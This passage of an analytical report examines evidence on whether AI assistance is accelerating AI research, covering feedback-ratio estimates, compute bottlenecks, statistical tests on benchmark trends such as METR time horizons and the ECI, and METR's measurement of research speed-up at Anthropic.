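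This puts AI on the threshold for full automation, but neither rate is known well enough to say which side it is on. Cunningham and colleagues list other estimates of algorithmic progress, which differ widely. One from 2025 gives 3.5-fold a year for the whole development process, and one from 2026 gives tenfold. Another 2025 study covers only pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data, and finds 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold for the largest. The computing power needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, on the standard measure of pretraining has fallen 700-fold in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year.

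If research effort triples every year, these figures give very different values of r:

| Estimated yearly gain in efficiency | What it covers | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Pretraining, small models | 0.4 |
| 2.5-fold | Pretraining, largest models | 0.8 |
| 3-fold | Pretraining | 1.0 |
| 3.5-fold | Whole process | 1.1 |
| 10-fold | Whole process | 2.1 |

The two highest values should count for more in judging how good AI systems become, because much recent progress has come after pretraining. But the tenfold figure may be a poor match for the assumed threefold annual growth in effort. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. If total effort has recently grown much faster than threefold a year, dividing recent progress by the older growth rate gives too high a value for r.

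Other work also puts r close to the threshold. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses growth rates from an AI company that imply an r of about 0.96. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, published by the research group Forethought, among studies finding that past software progress would not have sustained itself without further feedback. That test is much stricter than whether r exceeds 1, because it requires that a fixed number of human researchers could have kept progress accelerating, while r accounts for an AI workforce that grows as the software improves.

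### Whether researchers can replace computing power

The derivation of the threshold relies on the assumption that doubling the number of AI researchers doubles the amount of research. Critics object that researchers test their ideas by training models, which requires chips. If the number of chips is fixed, having a thousand times as many researchers may mostly lengthen the wait for chips.

How much this matters depends on how easily researchers can replace computing power. The forum post considers an intermediate case that gives computing power a weight of two-thirds in research and labour one-third. Doubling the number of researchers multiplies research output by 2^(1/3), an increase of only 26%. The one-third weight on labour divides the effective returns by three, from 0.96 to about 0.3, so r would have to exceed 3 for the process to sustain itself. Even with r = 1, if the first doubling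 took 12 months, the next two would take 19 and 30 months.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used data to estimate the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power, which measures how much companies shift from one to the other when their relative prices change. If it is above 1, enough extra researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power, but if it is below 1, the fixed supply of chips limits research output. In that case, a software-only explosion would require improvements to become so much easier to find as software advances that human researchers alone could cause one. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible.

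Whitfill and Wu use 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. This gives an elasticity of 2.58, which suggests that computing power and researchers can easily replace each other. But the largest models also grew, so an experiment at close to their scale needed more chips each year. When Whitfill and Wu counted such experiments instead of raw computing power, the elasticity was −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

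The data don't show which of the two results is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing power, so they took a press report that OpenAI's was a third of its training computing power in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. They acknowledge that their second estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio has changed. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for the same company and year, in which experiments used 90% of the research and development computing power and final training runs used 10%. A different ratio would not affect either elasticity if it stayed constant, but the disagreement shows that outsiders know little about the ratio.

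One reply to the objection is that better researchers waste fewer experiments. They can choose more promising ideas and test them on small models. If results from a model a thousandth of the full size carry over reliably, the same chips allow a thousand times as many experiments. A one-off gain like this raises the limit but doesn't remove it, so AI would have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments. More efficient algorithms don't help by themselves, because they reduce the compute needed for full-sized models and experiments in the same proportion, and companies use the compute saved to train more capable models.

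AI companies can also buy more chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds an economic loop in which higher output pays for more research. In its simulation, complete automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors produce infinite growth within six years, and bottlenecks do not prevent it if automation spreads quickly enough. Whitfill and Wu asked a different question, in which computing power stays fixed. Outsiders could also see growth of this kind coming more easily, since factories and power stations are easier to count than improvements in software.

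Human labour could also be a bottleneck. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates software gains that let a company run more copies of an AI on research from gains that let AI do tasks only people could do before. If research requires both tasks AI can do and tasks only people can do, adding copies of the same AI eventually stops helping, and only the second kind of gain removes the bottleneck. The paper models the replacement of human researchers but not shortages of computing power for experiments.

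Companies could test the objection directly by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest an easier alternative: asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. They consider the current evidence inconclusive on how well labour and computing power can substitute for each other.

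### Predicting a critical point from below

Physicists faced a similar problem in 1942, when Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago built the first nuclear reactor by stacking uranium and graphite in layers. In such a pile, each neutron gives rise to an average of k neutrons in the next generation. Below k = 1 every chain dies out, but it first produces

1 + k + k² + … = 1/(1 − k)

neutrons for each one that comes from an outside source. This multiplication is 2 at k = 0.5, 10 at k = 0.9 and 100 at k = 0.99. Its graph shoots upwards only near the end, but its inverse, 1 − k, falls steadily to zero. The team measured the neutrons as the pile grew, plotted an inverse quantity of this kind and extended the line to predict the layer at which the reaction would sustain itself. They therefore had their warning before the crossing, without needing to see any runaway growth.

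The simplest models of AI research use the same formula. Suppose new staff and chips alone would make software improve at some steady rate, and each 1% of improvement leads to a further k% through the feedback. That k% leads to another k²%, and so on, so the total rate is 1/(1 − k) times the original rate.

Cunningham and colleagues provide the numbers for a rough estimate of k. By their figures, doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index. With r = 1, the process sustains itself if those points at least double research productivity, which requires a gain of about 15% per point. From reports of how much AI speeds up engineers' work, they estimate that the gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. Dividing 9 by 15 gives a k of about 0.6, so the feedback would eventually make software progress 2.5 times as fast as staff and chips alone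 would. At a gain of 12% per point the multiplier would be 5, and at 13.5% it would be 10. The inverse of the multiplier falls in a straight line as the gain rises, from 0.4 at 9% to zero at 15%.

The best candidate for the role that Fermi's measurements played is thus k, the gain in research productivity per point of capability divided by the gain needed to sustain the process. Cunningham and colleagues call tracking this ratio and projecting when it will pass 1 "arguably the most important empirical exercise" on the subject. The present estimate of 0.6 is much too uncertain for such a projection, since an error of a factor of 1.7 would be enough to move it to 1. If r were 2.1, as the highest estimate of algorithmic progress implies, the required gain would be about 7%, and AI would already have crossed the threshold. If experiments are the bottleneck, however, faster engineers add less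 to research than the estimated 9%. In surveys that Cunningham and colleagues cite, technical workers reported becoming 1.4 to 2 times as productive with AI, while Anthropic reported a roughly fourfold gain for one of its 2026 models.

Fermi's team also had a steady outside source of neutrons and added material in small steps, whereas AI companies keep adding staff and chips, and a single new model may be a large step. Plotting the inverse of the observed speed-up would therefore be misleading. If better tools triple the speed of research once, the inverse is one-third, which looks like k = 0.67 whatever the true value is. Analysts would have to measure the feedback itself over several generations of models.

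Measuring it in one company may not be enough either. Burtsev shows that companies can each be below the threshold but above it together, because they learn from each other. Suppose each of two similar companies has a reproduction number of 0.7 from its own improvements and gains another 0.4 from its rival's. Together they have a reproduction number of 1.1, but an auditor who looked only at the feedback inside either company would measure 0.7, which is below the threshold of 1.

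Ord doubts that any measurement over a limited range can confirm or rule out an explosion, since the strength of the feedback may change later. He would treat a value of k above 1 as limited evidence, and wants companies to report their generation times too. Such a measurement would be useful for governance even if it only showed that k was rising towards 1. If the gain per point of capability rose from 9% by two percentage points a year, it would reach 15% in three years, just long enough for a 30-month response. At four points a year, legislators would have 18 months. Cunningham and colleagues say that the gain has been increasing, but the companies hold the data needed for a better estimate. For instance, there are no public figures for how much of their research spending goes on running AI researchers.

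## Statistical tests for acceleration in AI capabilities

AI companies hold the best data on how much AI speeds up research, but anyone can study the published scores of their models. If AI were making research much faster, those scores should eventually rise faster too. A faster rise would not prove that AI's effect on research was the cause. Analysts first have to establish whether scores are rising faster at all, using only a few dozen models and some invented scales.

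### One line or two

Suppose an analyst plots the scores of 12 record-setting models against their release dates and fits a single straight line. The line misses most of the points slightly, and its total error is the sum of the squared misses. The analyst then picks a date and fits one line to the models before it and another to the models after it. Two lines never fit worse than one, because they have four adjustable numbers instead of two, so the analyst has to test whether the fit improves by more than chance would explain.

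Statisticians call this a Chow test. If there is no break and the points scatter randomly around one line, the probability that a second line will cut the error to a fraction q of its original size, or less, is

p = q^((n − 4)/2)

where n is the number of models. With 12 models, chance alone would halve the error about 6% of the time, which narrowly misses the usual 5% standard. With 20 models it would do so only 0.4% of the time.

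The formula is valid only if the analyst chose the date in advance. An analyst who tries every date and keeps the best one will find what look like strong breaks in pure noise. To correct for this, the analyst can simulate many series with no break, run the same search on each, and count how often it finds an improvement as large as the real one. A significant result can also come from a one-time jump with no change in the rate of progress, because two parallel lines with a jump between them will also fit the data better than a single line. AI models are also not independent draws, because each company builds on its previous model, so a lucky stretch can last for several releases and look like a new trend.

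### The break in 2024

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used a simpler rule. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one index, using the method behind the ECI. They then fitted a line with one bend, estimating the bend's date as part of the fit, and counted the change as an acceleration if the slope after the bend was more than twice the slope before it.

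Ho and colleagues first tested the rule on synthetic data, where they knew the right answer. When they made capabilities suddenly improve twice as fast, the rule usually detected the change within two or three months. But when they generated data with no acceleration, it still reported one 38% of the time on average, with rates from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. If the rule detected every real acceleration, and one in ten of the periods it was applied to contained one, only about 23% of its alarms would be true. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate further, not as proof.

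On the real data, the rule put the bend in April 2024. The slope rose from 0.352 to 0.689 index units a year, or 1.95 times, just short of the paper's cut-off of 2 for detecting an acceleration. A miss that small is weak evidence either way. The paper's formula for converting the index into time horizons implies that the doubling time fell from about 6.4 months to 3.3.

The most likely cause is the arrival of reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released the first of these, o1-preview, in September 2024, five months after the estimated bend. The gap may come from the method, since a sudden rise in September will pull the estimated bend earlier if the fitted line can bend but not jump.

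Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests for a sudden jump in capabilities as well as continuous acceleration. It fits eight candidate curves to each of four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML, a test of writing code under tight constraints. One curve is a straight line, one is a line that can bend, and one consists of separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models. The other five speed up continuously, and the most extreme is a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a definite date.

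Epoch AI judged the candidate curves by how well they predicted later scores, because a flexible curve can always be made to fit past data closely. It fitted each curve to the early part of the record, measured its error on the next six months of scores, then added one more observation and repeated the process until the data ran out. It also prepared the data in four ways, for example to keep a burst of minor releases from looking like fast progress, and the main conclusions held in all four.

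Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Across them, the separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. This candidate had an unfair advantage, however, because Epoch AI chose it in 2026, knowing when reasoning models had appeared and that they mattered. A forecaster at the start of 2024 could not have included it.

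Which curve is right matters for the question of feedback. If it is two separate lines, progress moved to a faster pace and stayed there, as it would after one good invention. If it is a continuously accelerating curve, progress keeps getting faster, as the models with r above 1 predict. Several of the accelerating curves also did well on individual measures, and Epoch AI could not pin down a growth rate. The tests therefore support an acceleration around 2024 much more strongly than they support any account of how the pace has changed since.

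WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted it best. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools, conditions that developers have not been training for. The data also covered only about a year before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a break in the trend.

The exception may still help explain the other three measures, which are concentrated in mathematics and programming. A computer can check answers in these fields automatically, so developers can use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and training strengthens whatever led to the correct ones. This works less well when nobody can quickly tell whether an answer is good. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a recent example in which METR had models design new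 AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. That result is evidence of how good today's models' judgment is, but it doesn't show whether their judgment is improving faster than it used to. Hardly anyone has a long enough series of measurements to test that.

### METR's doubling times

METR's series goes back further than most. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster in 2024. In early 2026 METR revised its task set, expanding it from 170 to 228 tasks, and re-estimated the doubling times. The next table gives both sets of results in days.

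| Models released | Original tasks | Revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 | 196 |
| Since 2023 | 165 | 131 |
| Since 2024 | 109 | 89 |

The doubling time gets shorter in each column as the starting date gets later, which suggests an acceleration. But the rows are also a warning. Changing the tasks cut the doubling time since 2023 by a fifth, although the models and the calendar were largely the same. On the revised tasks, estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. (The first row hardly moves because METR did not retest the models from before 2023 and reused their old estimates.)

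In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gave the latest estimate of the doubling time, about 3.6 months (110 days). It used new, harder tasks, on which public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours. The estimate is half that of the 2025 paper. It is slightly longer than the 89 days in the table, but this difference means little because the tasks are different.

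A doubling time of 3.6 months equals tenfold growth a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a post written soon after the revision, had already estimated tenfold growth a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027 as reinforcement learning came to use a sizable share of computing power. By November 2026 there was no sign of that slowdown and no clear sign of a further speed-up. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi accepts that the public models alone could be read as showing one jump with an otherwise unchanged growth rate, but rejects that reading when the unreleased models in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) are included.

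### What a time horizon leaves out

The measure is weakest on long tasks. People had timed only five of the 31 revised tasks that would take eight hours or more, and METR estimated the times for the rest. The horizon for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, was about 12 hours, but *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives a range of 5 to 66 hours. By May, Claude Mythos Preview had reached about 16 hours, according to *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* calls measurements above 16 hours on the revised tasks unreliable.

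These problems affect the level of the horizon more than its growth. If every human time were overestimated by a factor of two, every horizon would be too, but the doubling time would stay the same. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, confirmed this by reanalysing the data to include uncertainty in the human times. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3, and counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

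An error that grows with the length of the task would be more serious, and ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test for one. For example, METR may have given its hardest tasks to its best people. Those tasks would then look shorter than they are, and the growth in time horizons would look slower than it is.

The other main objection is that the tasks are unlike real work. Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph* that a computer scores all of them, none involve other agents, and few penalize mistakes or limit resources. He also objects that METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of people. METR concedes much of this. Its human testers come to each task without the background an employee would have, so METR compares a two-hour task to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours.

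Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares METR's trend with work inside AI companies. He estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take people about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, 33 and 41 times shorter than METR's trend would suggest. Part of the gap arises because the two measures time different people, and an expert who knows the project may work up to ten times as fast as METR's testers. Naam argues that a large gap remains and is growing.

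The level of his estimate suggests that a 27-hour horizon does not mean three days of an engineer's job. The evidence on growth is more mixed. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents completed 23% of research tasks lasting two to four hours in March 2026 and 35% of those lasting four to eight hours in October. At a success rate of about a quarter, the length of task they could complete therefore more than doubled in seven months. This is consistent with METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, but also with one close to the earlier estimate of seven.

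### One benchmark with two answers

The clearest statistical break so far is in research skill. In October 2026, *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models design experiments and interpret the results. The model under test proposed experiments in AI research, and a second model, the same in every run, wrote the code and reported back. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same rules, with the same 40 hours on one chip. The best human attempt at each of the eight tasks was the standard for the models.

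They scored the results in two ways. The compute multiplier is the computing time the expert needs to reach a given result divided by the time the model needs. The performance multiplier compares the final results, regardless of how long each took.

A Chow test with an unknown break date found a break in the compute multiplier's trend on 11 December 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5.2. If there were no break, the probability of an improvement in fit this large would be below 0.1%, after allowing for the search over dates. The multiplier doubled every 14.0 months before the break (95% range 6.6 to 54 months) and every 3.0 months after it (1.7 to 5.0 months). The ranges are wide but do not overlap. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much computing time as the experts.

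The performance multiplier from the same runs doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period. A test for a break in this trend gave a p-value of 0.12, which neither rules out chance nor shows that progress was steady.

Both results can be right. Suppose an expert scores 98 after 20 hours and 100 after 40, while a model reaches 100 after 20 hours. The model makes the same progress in half the time, so its compute multiplier is 2. If it scores 102 after 40 hours, its performance multiplier is only 1.02. When extra effort brings smaller and smaller gains, a large saving in time becomes a small improvement in the result, which a test on eight tasks might not detect. Which multiplier is more useful depends on the question. For the models of self-improvement, it is probably the compute multiplier, because a company with a fixed number of chips cares how much research it gets from each hour on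 them.

Jaffe and Sherburn also plotted the compute multiplier against the ECI instead of the date. The multiplier doubled with every 15.7 ECI points before the break and every 4.6 after it. Combined with the doubling times, this implies that the ECI of the leading models rose by about 13 points a year before the break and 18 after it. By this rough calculation, general capability grew about 1.4 times as fast after the break, while the gain in experimental skill per ECI point more than tripled. So most of the break is specific to this skill, or to this way of measuring it.

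The new trend may be a poor guide to future progress. The tasks are deliberately easy to score, and Jaffe and Sherburn say a different set of tasks, computing budget or group of experts could change the doubling time. They also had a model classify 540 of the submissions by originality. Most of these tuned or combined known methods, and none contained a newly invented component. If further progress requires invention, it could slow.

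### Two technologies that may level off

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued in February 2026 that METR's data fitted a coming plateau at least as well as continued exponential growth. In their account, the smooth curve is really the work of two technologies, the underlying language model and the reasoning that developers later added to it. Each follows an S-curve, growing quickly at first and then levelling off. The two multiply each other:

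horizon = a × B × (1 + c × R)

Here B is the quality of the base model, R is the quality of its reasoning, and a and c are constants. As B levels off, a fast-rising R keeps the total growing. They also prove that a product of several such curves, starting one after another, can look roughly exponential until the last curve levels off. So a long run of exponential growth is poor evidence that the next invention will arrive in time to sustain it.

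They estimated that the midpoint of the base model's curve was in November 2024 and that of the reasoning curve in June 2026. They also fitted a single S-curve directly to the horizons, and its midpoint, in June 2025, had already passed.

That single curve failed almost at once because its ceiling was too low. An S-curve of this kind reaches half its ceiling at its midpoint, which here was June 2025. METR's estimates for the leading models before and after that date were 94 and 138 minutes, so the ceiling would be about four hours. METR had already estimated nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 on the original tasks, though with a very wide range, and by May 2026 the record was around 16 hours.

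The two-technology version's forecast was closer, but still too low. It stayed near METR's exponential until July 2026 and then fell below it. The newest model in the data had a time horizon of just under three hours in November 2025, so doubling every seven months gives about six hours by July. Public models had already reached about 12 hours in February.

The plateau had looked convincing partly because of how Ge and colleagues measured the fit. Their single S-curve had an average squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, but they calculated these errors in minutes. An error of 17 minutes for a model with a three-hour time horizon adds 289 to the total, while an error of five minutes for a model with a five-minute horizon adds only 25. The few newest models therefore determine which curve has the lower error. METR fits its curve to logarithms, so an error by a factor of two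 counts equally at any length. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair for this reason, and that they tested every curve on the same data they had used to fit it.

Their dates were wrong, but the idea behind them could still be right, because a later midpoint for reasoning or a third technology would fit the new results. This flexibility is also a weakness, since enough S-curves can fit any record after the fact. METR declines to fit S-curves for a related reason. Before growth has started to slow, tiny differences in the data lead to very different estimates of the ceiling.

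### Whether the axis has equal units

Every test so far assumes that equal steps along the capability axis represent equal amounts of progress. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has this property. A rise of ten degrees Celsius is the same increase in temperature from any starting point, but nobody has shown that a gain of ten ECI points or an extra hour of time horizon is always the same increase in capability.

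The next table shows why this matters. In it, the time horizon doubles every six months, as in the earlier example. The last column gives the success rate on four-hour tasks, calculated from the horizon with a version of METR's formula.

| Month | Time horizon in hours | Doublings so far | Success on four-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 20% |
| 6 | 2 | 1 | 33% |
| 12 | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| 18 | 8 | 3 | 67% |
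| 24 | 16 | 4 | 80% |

The hours curve steeply upwards on an ordinary axis but form a straight line on a logarithmic axis, where equal steps represent doublings. The success rate rises at an increasing pace, then more slowly. All three columns describe the same models, but a test for acceleration would give a different result for each.

Lewis shows that this difficulty is real. Across METR's models, every extra 6% of tasks completed corresponds to about one doubling of the time horizon. The same progress therefore looks roughly steady when plotted as the share of tasks completed, but explosive when plotted as the time horizon in hours.

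Measuring progress on a linear scale also leads to odd conclusions. By the figures Lewis uses, Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had 719, so in minutes that single update was a bigger advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5. A logarithmic scale avoids this, and it may suit the way people work, since the time a person needs seems to grow exponentially with the difficulty of the task. But employers pay for time, so someone interested in the economy might prefer the linear scale. Lewis concludes that the data can't determine which scale is right.

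The ECI has a similar weakness. To turn benchmark scores into points, Epoch AI assumes that scores on every benchmark follow an S-curve of the same basic shape as models improve. This assumption determines how many points separate one model from the next, and other shapes fit the data about as well. Lewis considers this a minor problem because changing the shape hardly changes the broad picture. He worries more that the benchmarks changed just when the trend seemed to bend.

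Smoothly rescaling the capability axis cannot produce a sharp bend in the trend. Models just before and just after the bend are at almost the same level, so the rescaling multiplies both slopes by the same number. A slope that increases by a factor of 1.95 at the bend therefore does so on the new axis too. A false bend would appear only if the size of the units changed abruptly at that level.

Lewis thinks this may have happened in 2024. Around then, researchers introduced many new benchmarks, mostly for mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which are the strengths of reasoning models. He estimates that scores on these benchmarks are about 1.5 times as sensitive to differences between models as scores on older ones. METR's tasks also come from different collections. The easiest quarter come mainly from a collection of very short software tasks and most of the others from a collection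 of longer ones, and the trend bends at about the point where models progress from the short tasks to the longer ones. The trend on WeirdML, which is a single benchmark, does not bend.

If Lewis is right, the ECI and the time horizon do not confirm each other, because they share a flaw. But a real acceleration would produce much the same results. Reasoning models would improve fastest on reasoning benchmarks, and WeirdML might miss the change because it tests something else. Lewis says his evidence is far from conclusive, and he did not recalculate the ECI using only older or only newer benchmarks. A better test would give models from before and after 2024 one large set of tasks that was not combined from separate sets. Until someone runs that test, an acceleration in 2024 is the most likely explanation of the data, but the claim that progress became exactly twice as fast deserves little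 confidence.

His objection applies differently to TasteVal. Its compute multiplier has meaningful units because computing time is a measurable quantity that can literally be halved. But the multiplier measures research efficiency on eight tasks, so a break in its trend is not necessarily a break in general AI capability.

### Claims that need no equal units

If one model beats another on nearly every benchmark, it is almost certainly more capable, and stretching the capability scale doesn't change that ranking. Lewis also allows rough comparisons between large and small gaps. For example, one can say that the United States is much closer to Iceland than to North Korea in how democratic it is, without having a unit of democracy.

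Claims about elapsed time also hold without equal units of capability, because months are equal. On METR's revised tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, had a time horizon of one hour, and Mythos Preview had one of about 16 hours by May 2026. That increase took 15 months, whether the advance in capability was large or small. Similarly, if cheaper models used to match the best ones after 12 months and now do so after six, their lag has halved on any capability scale. But a test for acceleration compares the time taken over one stretch of progress with the time taken over the next, which requires measuring both stretches in equal units.

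The feedback ratio k, about 0.6 on Cunningham and colleagues' figures, depends little on the size of an ECI point. If points were half the size, a doubling of software efficiency would add twice as many, and each would bring about half the gain in research productivity, so k would stay nearly the same. This holds only if the figures for points per doubling and productivity gain per point come from the same part of the scale.

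Forecasts depend on the choice of axis, but testing them can also help to choose one. In the table, the horizon at month 24 is 16 hours. If the danger begins at 40 hours, an analyst who extends the latest gain of eight hours per half-year will expect the crossing in 18 months, while one who extends the doublings will expect it in eight. For the next half-year, the first analyst would predict a horizon of 24 hours and the second 32, so a new measurement could favour one forecast even if nobody knows which axis shows true capability. Epoch AI's comparison of curves works on the same principle. A government that needs 30 months to respond would already be too late under either forecast.

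## Measurements inside AI companies and the thresholds they set

Public scores can show that models are improving faster, but not whether AI's help with the research is the reason. Finding that out requires measuring the work itself. Researchers have run experiments with programmers, surveyed people who use AI in their jobs and, in one case, spent eleven weeks going through an AI company's records.

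### Trials with programmers

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, asked 16 developers to list tasks they wanted to do on large software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly allowed or barred AI tools for each of the 246 tasks.

Beforehand, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Tasks took 19% longer with AI than without it (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but the developers still believed afterwards that AI had cut their time by 20%.

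That trial used tools from early 2025, so the slowdown it found is a poor guide to the effect of current tools. The gap between how fast participants felt they worked and their measured speed is more relevant, because most later evidence from inside AI companies relies on people's accounts of their own work.

METR, which had run the trial, began a second one in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. The results, which METR (2026) published in February, suggest a speed-up. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR calls this very weak evidence about the size of the effect, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI.

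Some refused to take part. Among those who did, 30% to 50% said they had held back certain tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided any task that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made the problem worse.

In a hypothetical case, a developer has ten tasks that each take ten hours without AI. AI makes no difference to seven of them and cuts the other three to an hour each, so the total falls from 100 hours to 73. If the developer leaves those three out of the trial, the trial will show no saving. As AI becomes more useful, people leave out more tasks, and such a trial can detect less of the benefit.

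Agents cause another difficulty, because developers often work on something else while an agent is running and then cannot say how long the first task took.

METR has considered several other designs. Assigning each developer, rather than each task, to work with or without AI would stop developers from choosing tasks, but the keenest AI users would decline to take part, and the trial would be less able to detect a real effect. Giving everyone the same fixed tasks avoids selection of both tasks and participants, but the tasks are no longer the developers' own work. An AI company could run a trial on its own staff more easily than METR can on volunteers, if it were willing to have some of its researchers work without AI for a month.

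### What employees report

Surveys are cheaper, but the answers depend heavily on the question. When METR (2026) surveyed technical workers in the spring, the median respondent claimed to work about three times as fast with AI, but to produce only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. Speed and value can differ because people use AI for work they would not have thought worth doing by hand.

Companies can count output without asking anyone, but the count needs interpreting. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its staff merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that under standard economic assumptions this means coding agents have more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. Some of his colleagues disagree. Kwa assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, and his estimate depends on this.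 In a simple model where coding has a weight of one-third in research and everything else stays the same, eight times as much code multiplies output by 8^(1/3), or 2. If AI needs twice as many lines for the same job, the real increase in code is fourfold and output is multiplied by only about 1.6.

*My picture of the present in AI*, an outside assessment from early 2026, gives a lower estimate, that engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic work about 1.6 times as fast with AI, up from 1.4 times at the start of the year. This estimate covers only engineering, which is one part of research.

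### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, Anthropic let METR study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time people on the work and held about 15 interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

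The records covered benchmark scores, training compute, the efficiency of algorithms over time, headcount, internal surveys and spending on AI agents. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive. As Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself, so it relied on Anthropic's scores for them.

Those scores were the most valuable information that outsiders lack. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models that finished training between July and October. METR placed them on the same timeline as public models by using the date when most employees got access.

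The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval is narrower than the real uncertainty because it accounts only for error in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of these variants fitted the data about equally well. Including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later rise look steeper than it was, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

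Most of METR's team concluded from the benchmarks and other evidence that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but said that a speed-up of 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise them. They had not expected a marked acceleration, because research gets harder as it goes on and past progress had depended on ever more computing power.

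They also explain why their estimate could be wrong. The true figure may be higher, since some growth rates seemed to have risen again recently. It may also be lower, because AECI favours tasks with checkable answers, and because Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary pace afterwards look like an acceleration.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

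METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thinks other non-AI causes mattered a great deal in late 2025, and one researcher told it that hiring was probably the biggest factor. By October 2026, METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, perhaps 80%, but called this estimate subjective and substantially uncertain. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share.

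If the pace of progress doubles and 80% of the increase is due to AI, then AI research acceleration, the factor by which AI's help speeds up progress, is about 1.7, not 2. If the old pace is 1 and the new one is 2, AI accounts for 0.8 of the increase, so the pace without it would be 1.2, and dividing 2 by 1.2 gives the acceleration. At the ends of METR's range, where the new pace is 1.3 or 3, the same 80% share gives an acceleration of 1.2 or 2.1. These figures leave out whatever help AI was already giving before October 2025.

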